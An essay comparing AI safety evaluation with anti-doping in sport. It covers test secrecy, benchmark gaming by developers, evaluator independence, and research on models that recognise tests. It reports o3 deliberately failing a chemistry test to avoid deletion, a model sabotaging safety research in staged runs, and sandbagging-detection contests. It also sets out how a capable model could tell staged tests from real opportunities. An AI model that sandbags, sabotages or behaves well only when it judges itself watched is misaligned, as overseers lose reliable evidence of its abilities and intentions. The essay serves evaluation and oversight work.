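A host that knows the test can also prepare for it. Rodchenkov helped develop a better test for the steroid oral turinabol, and he advised the Russian ministry on which drugs the testers at the 2012 London Olympics were least likely to detect. An AI developer that hosts an evaluation can read the questions as they arrive and could later train a model on them. Even without the questions, a developer that knows the scoring method could use it to raise a score without making the model safer.

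Some developers offer to keep no record of certain customers' prompts. Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether evaluators get these terms, or whether anyone could verify that a developer was following them. The risk that a developer will keep the questions already affects how tests are run. When OpenAI's o3 took the ARC-AGI reasoning test, the organisers used a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private one. Another reason to keep tests of hacking or weapons knowledge secret is that the questions themselves may be dangerous.

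Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, and define it in terms of what each side knows. Let P be the information that one side wants to keep private and R the information it needs from the other, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. The problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅ and P(E) ∩ R(M) ≠ ∅

The evaluator may want to see the model's internal activity, which the developer treats as a trade secret. The developer may want to watch the test to make sure the evaluator keeps to the agreed limits. This is a reasonable concern after the incidents of July 2026, when models being tested reached real computer systems, but watching the test would also let the developer see the questions.

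Bucknall and colleagues consider three solutions:

- **A trusted intermediary** could see both the model and the questions and pass on only what each side needs. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would need to trust the intermediary.
- **Cryptography** can prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data behind it. The existing schemes for AI audits protect the model but let its owner see the test. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no method that could prove a developer wasn't recording an evaluator's prompts.
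- **Sealed hardware** could hide the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. An early demonstration could run only fixed question sets, and it revealed the model's design to the evaluator.

Schnabl and colleagues' procedure also keeps both the model and the questions confidential, but it produces only an overall result. That suits a fixed set of questions better than elicitation, where evaluators need to read the model's attempts and change their approach. For now, an intermediary looks more practical for elicitation. It could monitor the test for security and have the power to stop it, without showing the developer the questions.

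**Objections.** Secret tests are harder for outsiders to criticise, and a bad question may go unnoticed for years. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could check evaluators' methods, and that less sensitive tests could be more open. Secrecy can also prevent developers from helping evaluators test better. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Giving evaluators more information about the model would provide much of that help without revealing the test, though evaluators might still spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew.

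Evaluators can also look for signs that questions have leaked. Suppose an evaluator randomly splits 400 equally difficult questions in half and tests one model on only the first half. If the developer's next model solves 70% of the used questions and 55% of the held-back ones, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 500. Training on the used questions could explain it. But this check uses up the held-back questions, so the evaluator needs a steady supply of new ones.

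### Testing as an ordinary customer

After release, an evaluator can buy access like anyone else and check whether customers are getting the tested model. A developer can't give special treatment to an evaluator it doesn't recognise. For comparison, the evaluator has to save the model's answers to a set of harmless prompts before release. Those answers should come from the model with the settings customers will have, not from a version without safeguards.

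The check can be cheap if the service reveals the probabilities of its output tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply and compared the probabilities over time. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI providers, supplied these probabilities.

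In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model using only its output. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely, because a tiny change to the model can then change which one appears. To find them, they set the randomness as low as possible, send each of many random prompts three times, and keep those that produce different first tokens. They send these prompts again later to check for changes. Finding enough prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services they tried.

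However, if an evaluator reuses the same prompts, a dishonest provider could recognise them and send only those to the genuine model, as Cai and colleagues point out. An evaluator should therefore use several ordinary accounts, spread the requests over weeks and include prompts that the developer has never seen. The contract would have to allow these accounts, because the developer might otherwise close them for breaking its terms of use.

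These methods can also detect harmless changes, such as a corrected system prompt. If a difference persists when the evaluator repeats the check, the developer should produce the signed record that explains it. The evaluator can then repeat the tests that the change might affect. If the developer has no record of a change, the evaluator should be able to inspect the weights and settings that customers are using.

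## What the tests still miss

Even an unannounced test with secret contents, run on the right model, can give the wrong result. In sport, researchers have used blood values and anonymous surveys to estimate how many dopers pass their tests. AI developers can distort results without refusing anyone access, and a model may be able to distort them without its developer's help.

### Fewer than one positive in a hundred samples

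Laboratories analysed 288,865 doping samples in 2023, and 0.80% of them led to an adverse analytical finding, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. The total was 12.5% higher than in 2022, when the rate was 0.77%. Neither year's total includes blood samples taken for the Athlete Biological Passport.

These figures count samples, not athletes. One athlete can account for several findings, and some findings lead to no case because the athlete had medical permission to use the drug. SwimSwam's *2023 Saw Significant Uptick in Positive Doping Cases* gives 2,301 adverse findings and 2,005 sanctions for the year. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* (Davoren, Rulison and colleagues, 2024) gives American figures by athlete. The US Anti-Doping Agency tested 3,229 athletes in 2021, and 32 of them, about 1%, received sanctions.

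Neither rate shows how common doping is. If no clean athlete ever tests positive, then:

positive rate = share of samples that come from dopers × chance that a doper's sample tests positive

A positive rate of 0.8% is compatible with very different amounts of doping.

| Samples that come from dopers | Chance that each one tests positive |
|---|---|
| 1% | 80% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 40% | 2% |

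The testing figures can't show which row is closest to the truth. A 4% chance is realistic, because one random test has about that chance of catching an athlete whose doping is detectable on 15 days a year. For some banned substances the chance is close to zero, because laboratories have no effective test for them.

Better testing can also raise the positive rate even as doping falls. In 2024, India had 260 positives in 7,113 samples, or 3.6% (National Herald, *India tops global doping violations list in WADA 2024 testing report*, 2025), while China had 43 in 24,214, or 0.2% (Srivastava, *India tops world body's doping numbers again*, 2025). Doping may be more common in India, Indian testers may be better at choosing whom to test, or Chinese tests may miss more.

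### Blood values at two world championships

The governing body for athletics took blood from every athlete at its 2011 world championships in Daegu, South Korea, and its 2013 championships in Moscow. In *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* (2020), Faiss, Saugy and colleagues used 3,683 of these samples to estimate how common blood doping was. They combined seven blood measurements into one score and compared the athletes' scores with those of two simulated groups, one clean and one taking small doses of EPO. As an invented example, if the simulated clean athletes averaged 0, the simulated dopers 1 and the real athletes 0.18, the estimate would be 18%. The method doesn't identify individual dopers, so it doesn't need the near certainty that a doping charge requires.

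Among endurance athletes, the estimated rate of doping was 18% in 2011 (95% confidence interval 14–22%) and 15% in 2013 (12–19%). Faiss and colleagues had expected doping to fall after athletics introduced the passport in 2011, but a difference this small could be due to chance. Estimates for individual countries changed far more. One country's fell from 74% to 9%, another's rose from zero to 27%, and two stayed at zero. These figures come from groups of 7 to 31 athletes, and some of the confidence intervals went above 100%, so only the largest changes are informative.

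The comparison between the two years has other weaknesses. Altitude affects the blood much as EPO does, and nobody had recorded how long the Daegu athletes spent at altitude, so the researchers had to assume a figure. They also treated a general drop in scores between the two events as a measurement effect and corrected for it, which could have hidden part of a real decline. The Moscow laboratory analysed the 2013 samples, and McLaren's investigation later found that it had helped to hide Russian doping.

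### What athletes admit in anonymous surveys

*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018) gives much higher figures, from a 2011 survey of 2,167 athletes at the Daegu championships and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha. Each athlete thought of a person whose date of birth they knew. If that person was born between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete said whether the birthday fell in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete said whether they had knowingly used a banned substance or method in the past 12 months.

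Only the athlete knew which question a "yes" referred to. But about a third of athletes would get the birthday question, and about half of those would say yes, so the researchers could still estimate the total:

share who say yes = 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × share who doped

If 46% say yes, the share who doped is (0.46 − 0.167) ÷ 0.667, or about 44%. The survey's actual estimates were 43.6% for Daegu (39.4–47.9%) and 57.1% for Doha (52.4–61.8%). After allowing for dishonest or careless answers, the researchers concluded that the true figures were at least 30% and 45%.

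In *Hidden figures* (2022), Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues questioned these results. They analysed a second survey from the same events. Athletes read five statements, one about doping and four about birthdays, and reported only how many were true. This gave doping estimates of 21.2% for Daegu and 10.6% for Doha. The researchers estimated that 32% of the Daegu athletes had not followed the second survey's instructions, and warned against assuming that the survey with the higher estimates must be closer to the truth. Most other indirect surveys of elite athletes had produced estimates between 0 and 25%.

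Careless answers could have inflated the first survey's estimate for Daegu. An athlete who picks an answer at random says yes half the time, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. But if the true figure for Daegu was 20%, nearly four in five athletes would have had to answer at random to produce an estimate of 43.6%. Random answers can't explain the Doha figure, because it is above 50%.

The first survey's lead author replied in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023). The five-statement survey had also put dietary supplement use among the Doha athletes at only 8.6%, while the birthday-question survey put it at about 70%, in line with other research. Athletes had to count the true statements in their heads, so some may have counted too few. When Ulrich and colleagues allowed for miscounting, the same answers gave doping estimates of at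 least 36.7% for Daegu and 39.9% for Doha. Their model fitted the Doha answers better than the earlier analysis did, but the Daegu answers worse.

Each side was defending a method that its lead author had developed or used before. The supplement result makes the 10.6% estimate for Doha hard to believe, but it doesn't prove that the highest estimates are right.

Broader reviews have estimated lower rates of doping than the Daegu and Doha survey did. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, pooled 34 studies and estimated that 22.6% of competitive athletes in multi-sport samples had doped at some time. *Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research* gives a pooled estimate of 14.3% of competitive athletes for the past year. It also reports that, in the studies that checked, an average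 of nearly 29% of respondents did not follow the instructions.

Estimates of how common doping is also depend heavily on how it is defined. Davoren and colleagues asked American elite athletes directly in 2020, and 6.5–9.2% of the 1,398 respondents reported using something prohibited in the past year. Cannabis use during competition was the most common, at 4.2%. Only 2.9% reported using the kinds of drugs or methods that athletes usually use to dope.

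These estimates are uncertain, and the most disputed are 15 years old, but all the overall estimates are several times higher than the rate of positive tests. Westmattelmann and colleagues reproduced this gap in a simulation where about 26% of athletes doped and testing caught about 1%.

No similar survey of AI developers appears to exist, but an independent body could use the birthday method to ask their staff whether they had seen anyone manipulate a safety test. The survey would need a lot of answers, because if the true figure was 5% and 500 people replied, the 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 10%. A single incident could also look like a common practice if fifty colleagues had witnessed it.

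### How developers can distort scores without refusing a test

Some of the best-documented cases in AI concern benchmarks, the public tests that developers use to compare and advertise their models. In one case, Meta entered an unreleased version of Llama 4 on LMArena. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft, 2026). He went further than Meta had in its disclosure at the launch.

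Developers can also try several versions privately and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would have been about 20 points too high on average, through luck alone.

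Developers can train on a benchmark's questions by accident, because many are on the web and end up in training data. Branford and Kraft report a common suspicion that developers tailor their training to SWE-bench, a test of programming, by choosing examples that closely resemble its tasks.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, hired mathematicians to write. The two kept their partnership secret until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and advertised the model's FrontierMath score. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Branford and Kraft go too far in writing that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", because a hidden conflict of interest is a reason to distrust a score but doesn't prove it wrong.

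| Case | What is established | What is still unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta entered one version on LMArena and released another, and its former chief AI scientist says the team used different models for different benchmarks | How much this raised the scores |
| FrontierMath | OpenAI funded the benchmark, and both sides kept this secret until the o3 announcement | That OpenAI trained a model on the problems |
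| SWE-bench | Training on very similar tasks can raise a score much as memorising the answers would | That a particular developer did this to raise its score |

These cases are closer to doping itself, which improves an athlete's results, than to beating a drug test, because none of them shows a developer hiding a dangerous ability. But the same methods would also work for hiding one. A developer could try many versions of a model and give evaluators the one with the lowest hacking score. It could also train a model to refuse the exact questions in a known weapons test, even though the model would still answer reworded versions.

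A falsely low danger score would probably be harder to notice than a falsely high benchmark score. Customers soon find out if a model programs worse than its developer advertised, and rivals have a reason to point it out. Few customers would discover that a model was better at making weapons than its safety report suggested, and those who did might not report it.

### When the model recognises the test

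According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model mistook real use for a test, since a model that called every conversation a test would score 100%. Still, the low disclosure rate is further evidence that a model's written remarks are a poor guide to what it has recognised.

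A model that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but models have cheated in staged experiments. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. o3 worked out the right answers, then deliberately submitted enough wrong ones to fail. The experiment shows that a model can sandbag without being told to, but it doesn't show how often models do so in ordinary tests, because the note gave o3 an unusually clear reason to fail.

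O'Brien also points out that developers used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the software for their own evaluations. A deceptive model could sabotage the test itself, as a dishonest laboratory worker could, and its answers alone might not reveal the sabotage.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could spot a model that was holding back. The researchers came from the AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and another team had to say which models were underperforming.

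The second team had mostly succeeded in a practice round with easier models, though it missed one sandbagger. In the real contest, it spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining internal activity, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly accused all three honest models. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, and classified two correctly. It would have got three right by declaring all five honest.

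| Method | What Taylor and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Reading answers and trying prompts | Unreliable, with many false alarms |
| Looking for signs of deception in internal activity | More promising, but harmless quirks in honest models also caused false alarms |
| Training on a correct example of the test task | Restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but also improved some honest ones |
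| Training on other tasks | Did not reliably remove or reveal sandbagging |

The third method needed only one correct example. It sometimes improved honest models too, so a sudden improvement after training is weaker evidence of sandbagging than it may seem. But to find out how dangerous a model is, an evaluator only needs to restore its full performance, not prove that it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this for now. An outside evaluator would need the right to train the model further and a correct example to train it on, which may not exist for a task that nobody has solved.

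The contest took 240 person-hours in total. The AI Security Institute had three working days with Opus 4.6, so a similar investigation would have needed ten people working full time.

These results show that evaluators can fail, but not how often. The contest and the practice round used only ten models in total, and only one team tried to detect the sandbagging. Both sandbaggers in the main contest came from the same base model, and the tests had clear right answers, unlike much real work. The opposing team had also trained the sandbaggers directly to underperform, so there was no written reasoning to give them away. A model that began sandbagging without being trained to might be easier to catch if it wrote down its plan, or harder if it resisted the extra training.

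### Tests that would cost too much to stage

Taylor and colleagues studied what models can do. Evaluators also want to know what a model would do if it had a real chance to cause harm. In a blog post, Vojta and Tomáš argue that evaluators can't learn this from testing before release if the model is at least as capable as a human expert, has harmful goals, plans ahead and knows roughly how its developer tests it. They don't argue that such a model is likely.

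Such a model can behave well by default and judge how hard its situation would have been to stage, without needing to be certain whether it is in a test. If somebody merely tells the model that it controls a nuclear arsenal, it should assume a test, because anyone could write that scenario in a minute. But if it is helping to build the next model at an AI company, with years of consistent internal records and colleagues who answer its messages, an outside evaluator could hardly have faked all of that, so the model could conclude that the opportunity was real.

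Staging a test gets harder as the scenario grows because the details have to agree with one another. Ten facts form 45 pairs that could conflict, while 1,000 facts form almost 500,000. The evaluator has to get all of them right because the model can detect the test from only a few errors. Important work also tends to require a lot of real information, so the situations in which a model could do the most harm would often be the hardest to fake. Vojta and Tomáš call this a conjecture and say they have no formal proof.

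One reader replied that a model can't be sure what year it is. An evaluator in 2032 might find it much easier to build a convincing simulation of 2026, and could use it to test an old stored model. Vojta agreed that evaluators should run such tests, but pointed out that they might come too late. A model that acted on every opportunity that looked real would have acted on the genuine one in 2026, before anyone could run the test.

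The same reader suggested that software could generate the test environment as the model explored it, and rewind whenever the model noticed a mistake. Vojta expected this to be expensive for complex situations, because a clever model would constantly notice mistakes, including some from much earlier in the test, and the evaluator would not always know what had made it suspicious. Building much of the environment properly in advance might be cheaper. The disagreement is unresolved, and AI tools that write convincing documents could lower the cost.

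Vojta and Tomáš also consider several countermeasures:

- **Giving the model less information**, both in tests and in real use, would make tests easier to fake. But a model can't do a company's accounts without seeing its finances.
- **Adding deliberate mistakes to real use** would make mistakes a less reliable sign of a test. They reject this idea, because a model could look for differences that nobody had thought to copy.
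- **Asking the model not to investigate** whether it is being tested would let evaluators treat snooping as a warning sign. However, some tasks reveal the answer to an honest model too.
- **Testing the model on real work**, with real data, is the option they find most promising.

Testing on real work is much cheaper for a developer than for an outsider, who would have to invent an AI company's records. With deep access, embedded evaluators could use the real records and run some scenarios that Vojta and Tomáš consider too expensive for outsiders. They would still have to prevent any harmful action from having real effects, without the model noticing that they had intervened.

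Even perfect tests would have to be frequent to catch misbehaviour before it happens in real use. Suppose a model can't tell tests from real use and misbehaves at random on a small share of occasions. If evaluators run nine tests for every real use, the first misbehaviour has about a 90% chance of happening in a test. If they run one test for every 100 real uses, the chance is about 1%.

Vojta and Tomáš conclude that, for a sufficiently capable model of this kind, passing every test is no evidence of how it will behave after release. A pass is still useful evidence about other models, including harmful ones that are careless or don't plan ahead. Current models don't follow this strategy consistently, since GPT-5.6 Sol continued to sabotage safety research in about 1% of the institute's staged runs. The argument also applies less to tests of ability, because an evaluator who can restore a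 model's full performance through training doesn't need to convince the model that the situation is real.

### What a surprise visit can catch

| Form of evasion | Does a surprise visit help? | What would help more |
|---|---|---|
| Turning safeguards on only for evaluators | Yes, because staff have no time to prepare | Continuous access |
| Giving evaluators a different version | Partly, if they can inspect the version in use | Hashes and attested hardware |
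| Trying many versions and reporting one | Partly, if they can read the records of every test run | A log that lists each version before its test |
| Training on the test questions | Very little, because the training is already over | New, secret questions |
| Hiding who paid for a test | Very little, unless they can read the contracts | A duty to disclose funding before the test |
| Sandbagging by the model | No | Further training on the test task |
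| Waiting for a chance too expensive to stage | No | Monitoring the model's real work |

Unannounced testing doesn't stop a model from recognising a test by its content. It has similar limits in sport, where it doesn't help a laboratory detect a substance for which it has no test. It also would not have prevented the swap at Sochi, which happened after the athletes had given their samples.

Evaluators could make better use of a surprise visit by checking work that the model has already done. If they picked transcripts at random from the developer's records, there would be no staged scenario for the model to recognise. But if a model misbehaved in one task out of 10,000, evaluators would have to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one case. Other AI models could do most of the reading, but they make mistakes, and a human reviewer might not notice a harmful step in a 100-page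 business plan either. By the time anyone found it, the company might already have carried out the plan.

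## Who pays, appoints and silences the testers

A well-timed test of the right athlete or model is useless if someone with a stake in the outcome can suppress the result. In several of the worst sports scandals of the past fifteen years, laboratories and passport experts found signs of doping, but officials sold, hid or delayed the findings.

Testers' independence depends on who pays them, who appoints them, who decides whom to test, who handles the results, and who decides what to publish. They can be independent in some of these respects but not in others.

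### Paid delays in athletics

The blood passport flagged many Russian athletes soon after athletics adopted it. Once experts agreed that a profile showed doping, the IAAF (now World Athletics) had to open a case. In late 2011 its president, Lamine Diack, gave his own legal adviser a role in managing the Russian cases. Some cases then stalled for months or years while the athletes kept competing, a few of them at the 2012 Olympics.

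Liliya Shobukhova, a Russian who had won the London and Chicago marathons, paid about €450,000 to have her doping case covered up. She received a ban anyway in 2014, and a company linked to Diack's son refunded €300,000. In 2020 a Paris court convicted Diack of corruption and sentenced him to four years in prison, two of them suspended. It found that athletes had paid about €3.45 million for protection. The court also convicted Gabriel Dollé, who had run the IAAF's anti-doping department.

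The Code lets WADA go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport when another body takes too long to decide a case. But WADA can do this only if it knows about the delay, and here the people who knew were taking money to keep quiet.

### Hidden positives in Moscow and in weightlifting

At Moscow's accredited laboratory, officials interfered before a doping case could begin. Richard McLaren, whose investigation also exposed the Sochi swap, called the method "disappearing positives". When a first screening found a banned drug, the laboratory told the sports ministry who the athlete was. A deputy minister then decided whether to let the case proceed or "save" the athlete, in which case the laboratory reported a negative result. McLaren found hundreds of positive screenings, in about 30 sports, that had gone through this process between 2011 and 2015.

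The rule that WADA also receives every result didn't help here, because the laboratory sent it the same false negative. WADA could detect tampering later because it had obtained an independent copy of the raw data from a whistleblower. When Russia handed over the official version in January 2019, investigators compared the two and found that someone had deleted evidence of positive tests. An AI evaluator that kept a copy of the raw test logs outside the developer's control could make the same comparison.

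Tamás Aján was general secretary and then president of the international weightlifting federation for more than four decades. National federations with too many positive tests had to pay fines, often in cash and to Aján personally. McLaren investigated this too, and in 2020 reported that $10.4 million was unaccounted for and that the federation's records contained 40 hidden positive tests, some of them from medallists. The German broadcaster ARD had also reported that many medallists had no recorded test in the year they won, though the federation denied the broadcaster's allegations.

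Aján resigned in 2020, and in 2022 the Court of Arbitration for Sport banned him for life. Much of the evidence of doping in weightlifting came from samples he didn't control. The 36 violations at the London Games emerged only because the IOC had kept the urine samples.

### The 23 Chinese swimmers

Twenty-three leading Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a prescription heart drug, at a meet in Shijiazhuang around New Year 2021. China's anti-doping agency, CHINADA, let them keep competing while it investigated. It concluded that they had swallowed traces of the drug in food from their hotel. China's Ministry of Public Security reported finding residue in the hotel kitchen about two months after the meet. CHINADA found no violation, so it announced nothing. WADA and swimming's international federation received the file and didn't appeal. Several of the swimmers won medals at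 the Tokyo Olympics that summer. The public learned of the case in April 2024 from ARD and the New York Times.

WADA defended its decision by saying that the pattern fitted contamination better than deliberate doping. The amounts of the drug in the urine were very low, the swimmers came from different parts of China but had stayed at the same hotel, and some of those tested more than once had switched between positive and negative. WADA also had no evidence to disprove CHINADA's account, and its outside lawyers advised that an appeal would fail.

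The US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) replied that this was irrelevant because liability is strict. Even accidental contamination is a violation, though the penalty may be zero. USADA argued that CHINADA should therefore have suspended the swimmers provisionally, disqualified their results at the meet and published the case. It also pointed out that nobody had explained how a heart drug got into a hotel kitchen.

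WADA asked Eric Cottier, a retired Swiss prosecutor, to review its conduct. He reported in July 2024 that WADA had shown no favouritism towards China and that its decision not to appeal was reasonable. He was more critical in his full report in September, where he said that CHINADA had departed from the rules and questioned why WADA had let this pass. USADA objected that WADA had chosen the reviewer and had limited him to whether it had been biased and whether its decision was reasonable. Both objections are fair, although neither shows that his answers were wrong.

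The known facts don't establish that the swimmers doped. But because the case was secret, rival swimmers and independent scientists couldn't challenge the kitchen theory in 2021, when the evidence was fresh. The Code made publication depend on finding a violation, which gave an agency that wanted to avoid publicity a reason not to find one.

### How WADA's funders use their influence

The Olympic movement and the world's governments each pay about half of WADA's budget and hold equal numbers of seats on its governing board, alongside some independent members. This is meant to stop either side from controlling the agency. Sports bodies have reason to avoid scandals at their events, and governments to protect their own star athletes. Neither can easily use WADA for these ends if the other resists, but both may prefer to avoid a fight with a powerful country.

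The United States, the largest government contributor, withheld its 2024 dues of about $3.6 million over WADA's handling of the Chinese case. It then lost its place on WADA's governing bodies under the agency's rules. The dispute remains unresolved. *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (Mile A Minute, 2026) reports that American and Russian dues were still unpaid in November 2026, and that WADA warned of pressure on its research funding and other programmes.

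The IOC, in turn, put pressure on the United States. When it awarded the 2034 Winter Games to Salt Lake City in July 2024, it added a clause that lets it cancel the contract if the United States undermines WADA's authority. The American complaint about secrecy was reasonable, but an agency that loses money when it upsets a funder has a reason to avoid doing so, whichever side is right.

### What sport changed, and whether it helped

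After the Russian scandals, several federations took anti-doping work away from the people who also promote the sport. World Athletics (then the IAAF) set up the Athletics Integrity Unit in 2017, with its own board and the power to investigate the federation's officials as well as its athletes. The International Testing Agency (ITA) began work in 2018.

The Athletics Integrity Unit and the International Testing Agency (ITA) have both acted against powerful people. In 2020, the Unit's case against Christian Coleman, the reigning 100 metres world champion, led to a two-year ban for whereabouts failures, which an appeal cut to 18 months. The Unit also charged senior officials of the Russian athletics federation over forged documents that excused a high jumper's missed tests. In weightlifting, the ITA reviewed more than a hundred old cases that nobody had dealt with properly, and brought the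 charges that led to Aján's life ban. Diack's and Aján's own staff probably would not have done any of this.

These cases show that the new bodies will pursue insiders, but they don't show that doping has fallen. Funding has also changed less than management has. World Athletics still pays for its integrity unit, and a federation that dislikes the ITA's work can decline to renew its contract.

National agencies are harder to reform because their governments usually fund them. The Code requires them to make operational decisions independently of sport and government, and bars anyone who helps run a national federation, an Olympic committee or a government sports department from taking part in those decisions. The 2027 edition keeps this principle, but a rule about who makes the decision is of limited use when the government supplies the facts. The rule was already in force when CHINADA closed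 the swimmers' case using evidence from a government ministry.

### Who pays AI evaluators

Evaluators of frontier models are less likely than sports bodies to rely on money from those they test, but they depend on AI companies for access. WADA can survive without American dues, but an evaluator that loses access to a company's internal models can't assess them, however much money it has.

METR accepts no money from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote earlier in *Quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees, within limits, and listed this among its conflicting incentives. METR's current donors include foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office.

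Other evaluators have different arrangements:

| Evaluator | Main sources of money | Tie to frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Free model access and tokens |
| Apollo Research | Began in 2023 on charitable grants | Needs access from the developers it studies |
| Epoch AI | Mostly grants and donations | Also takes money from large AI companies, such as Google |
| Goodfire | Private investors | Anthropic invested in 2025; Goodfire now assesses OpenAI |
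| Accenture | Fees from business clients | Business partner of Anthropic, which it also evaluates |
| AI Security Institute and CAISI | Taxpayers | Developers give access voluntarily |

The Epoch AI entry comes from Epoch AI's *Support us*. Accenture's position is the most awkward. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture may meet that test, because Anthropic is a small part of its business. But a damaging evaluation could hurt Accenture's own sales, because the two companies announced a multi-year partnership in December 2025 to sell AI services to other firms.

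**Free tokens** can be worth a lot. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, an hour at the highest usage limit OpenAI gave METR after the Hugging Face attack would cost $24,000. An evaluator needs a company's tokens to test its models, much as a doping officer needs the athlete's bathroom to collect a sample. But METR also uses free tokens for general research and engineering, and those tokens are closer to a donation. A simple fix would be to publish the value of all free tokens and pay for any that aren't needed for an assessment.

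**Donors' investments** raise a less direct problem. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators. For example, METR has received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Bak-Coleman asks whether people would trust an environmental watchdog with similar ties to BP and Shell. He anticipates the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, but thinks the public would still doubt the evaluators' independence.

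Donors could also bias evaluators towards overstating AI's risks. Many of these donors belong to or sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that has spent heavily on preventing AI catastrophes. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to the movement. A donor who fears AI might reward alarming findings, while one who owns Anthropic shares might prefer reassuring ones, and Tallinn is plausibly both. Bak-Coleman's map of connections supports asking evaluators to disclose their large donors' holdings in AI companies, which would take very little effort, though it doesn't show that any donor changed a result.

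### Staff who move between evaluators and developers

Few people can test frontier models well, and many of them have worked for a developer or could soon do so for much higher pay. Their experience is useful, since someone who helped build a monitoring system knows where it might fail. But a tester who hopes to join a company has a reason to judge it leniently.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Its checklist covers whether staff on an evaluation also work for the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this misses people who recently left or consulted for a company, or are discussing a job there. He gives the example of a researcher who moved from OpenAI to METR and then worked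 on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The checklist did not record the earlier job. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

During METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one team member discussed a role with the company, received an offer and declined it. The checklist's answer on simultaneous employment was correctly "no", but METR disclosed the talks in the same report and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This was more than the standard required. The standard should be raised to match, because another evaluator could give the same answer without disclosing such talks.

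Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling its own evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. This matters for Goodfire's work at OpenAI because Anthropic bought a stake in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't disqualify Goodfire for that alone. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls the company. American cardiology bodies offer a workable model for such cases. They let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion of a guideline but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

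### Companies that can leave, and subjects they can drop

Sports officials choose whom to test, while AI developers can still decide whether to take part. In its early 2026 exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR first wrote a private report for each company. A company could leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR says it allowed this partly because its work depends on good relationships with companies.

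If companies can withdraw without disclosure, a public report can mislead even if everything in it is true. Suppose ten companies take part, three have serious problems, and two of those three leave after reading their private reports. The public report would then cover eight companies and find serious problems at one, or 12.5%, instead of the true 30%. METR's report covers four companies, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and then left. Evaluators could at least publish how many companies started, without naming those that quit.

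A developer can also stay in an assessment but withdraw a subject from it. In the autumn assessment, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The public knows about it because METR disclosed it. Under a firmer agreement, the company could object to a question before the work began, but could remove it later only by giving a reason that would be published.

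### From secrecy agreements to redactions

Evaluators have gained more freedom to publish since their first tests. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the findings to influence a release. Some later agreements let METR publish, but only after the company had reviewed and approved the report.

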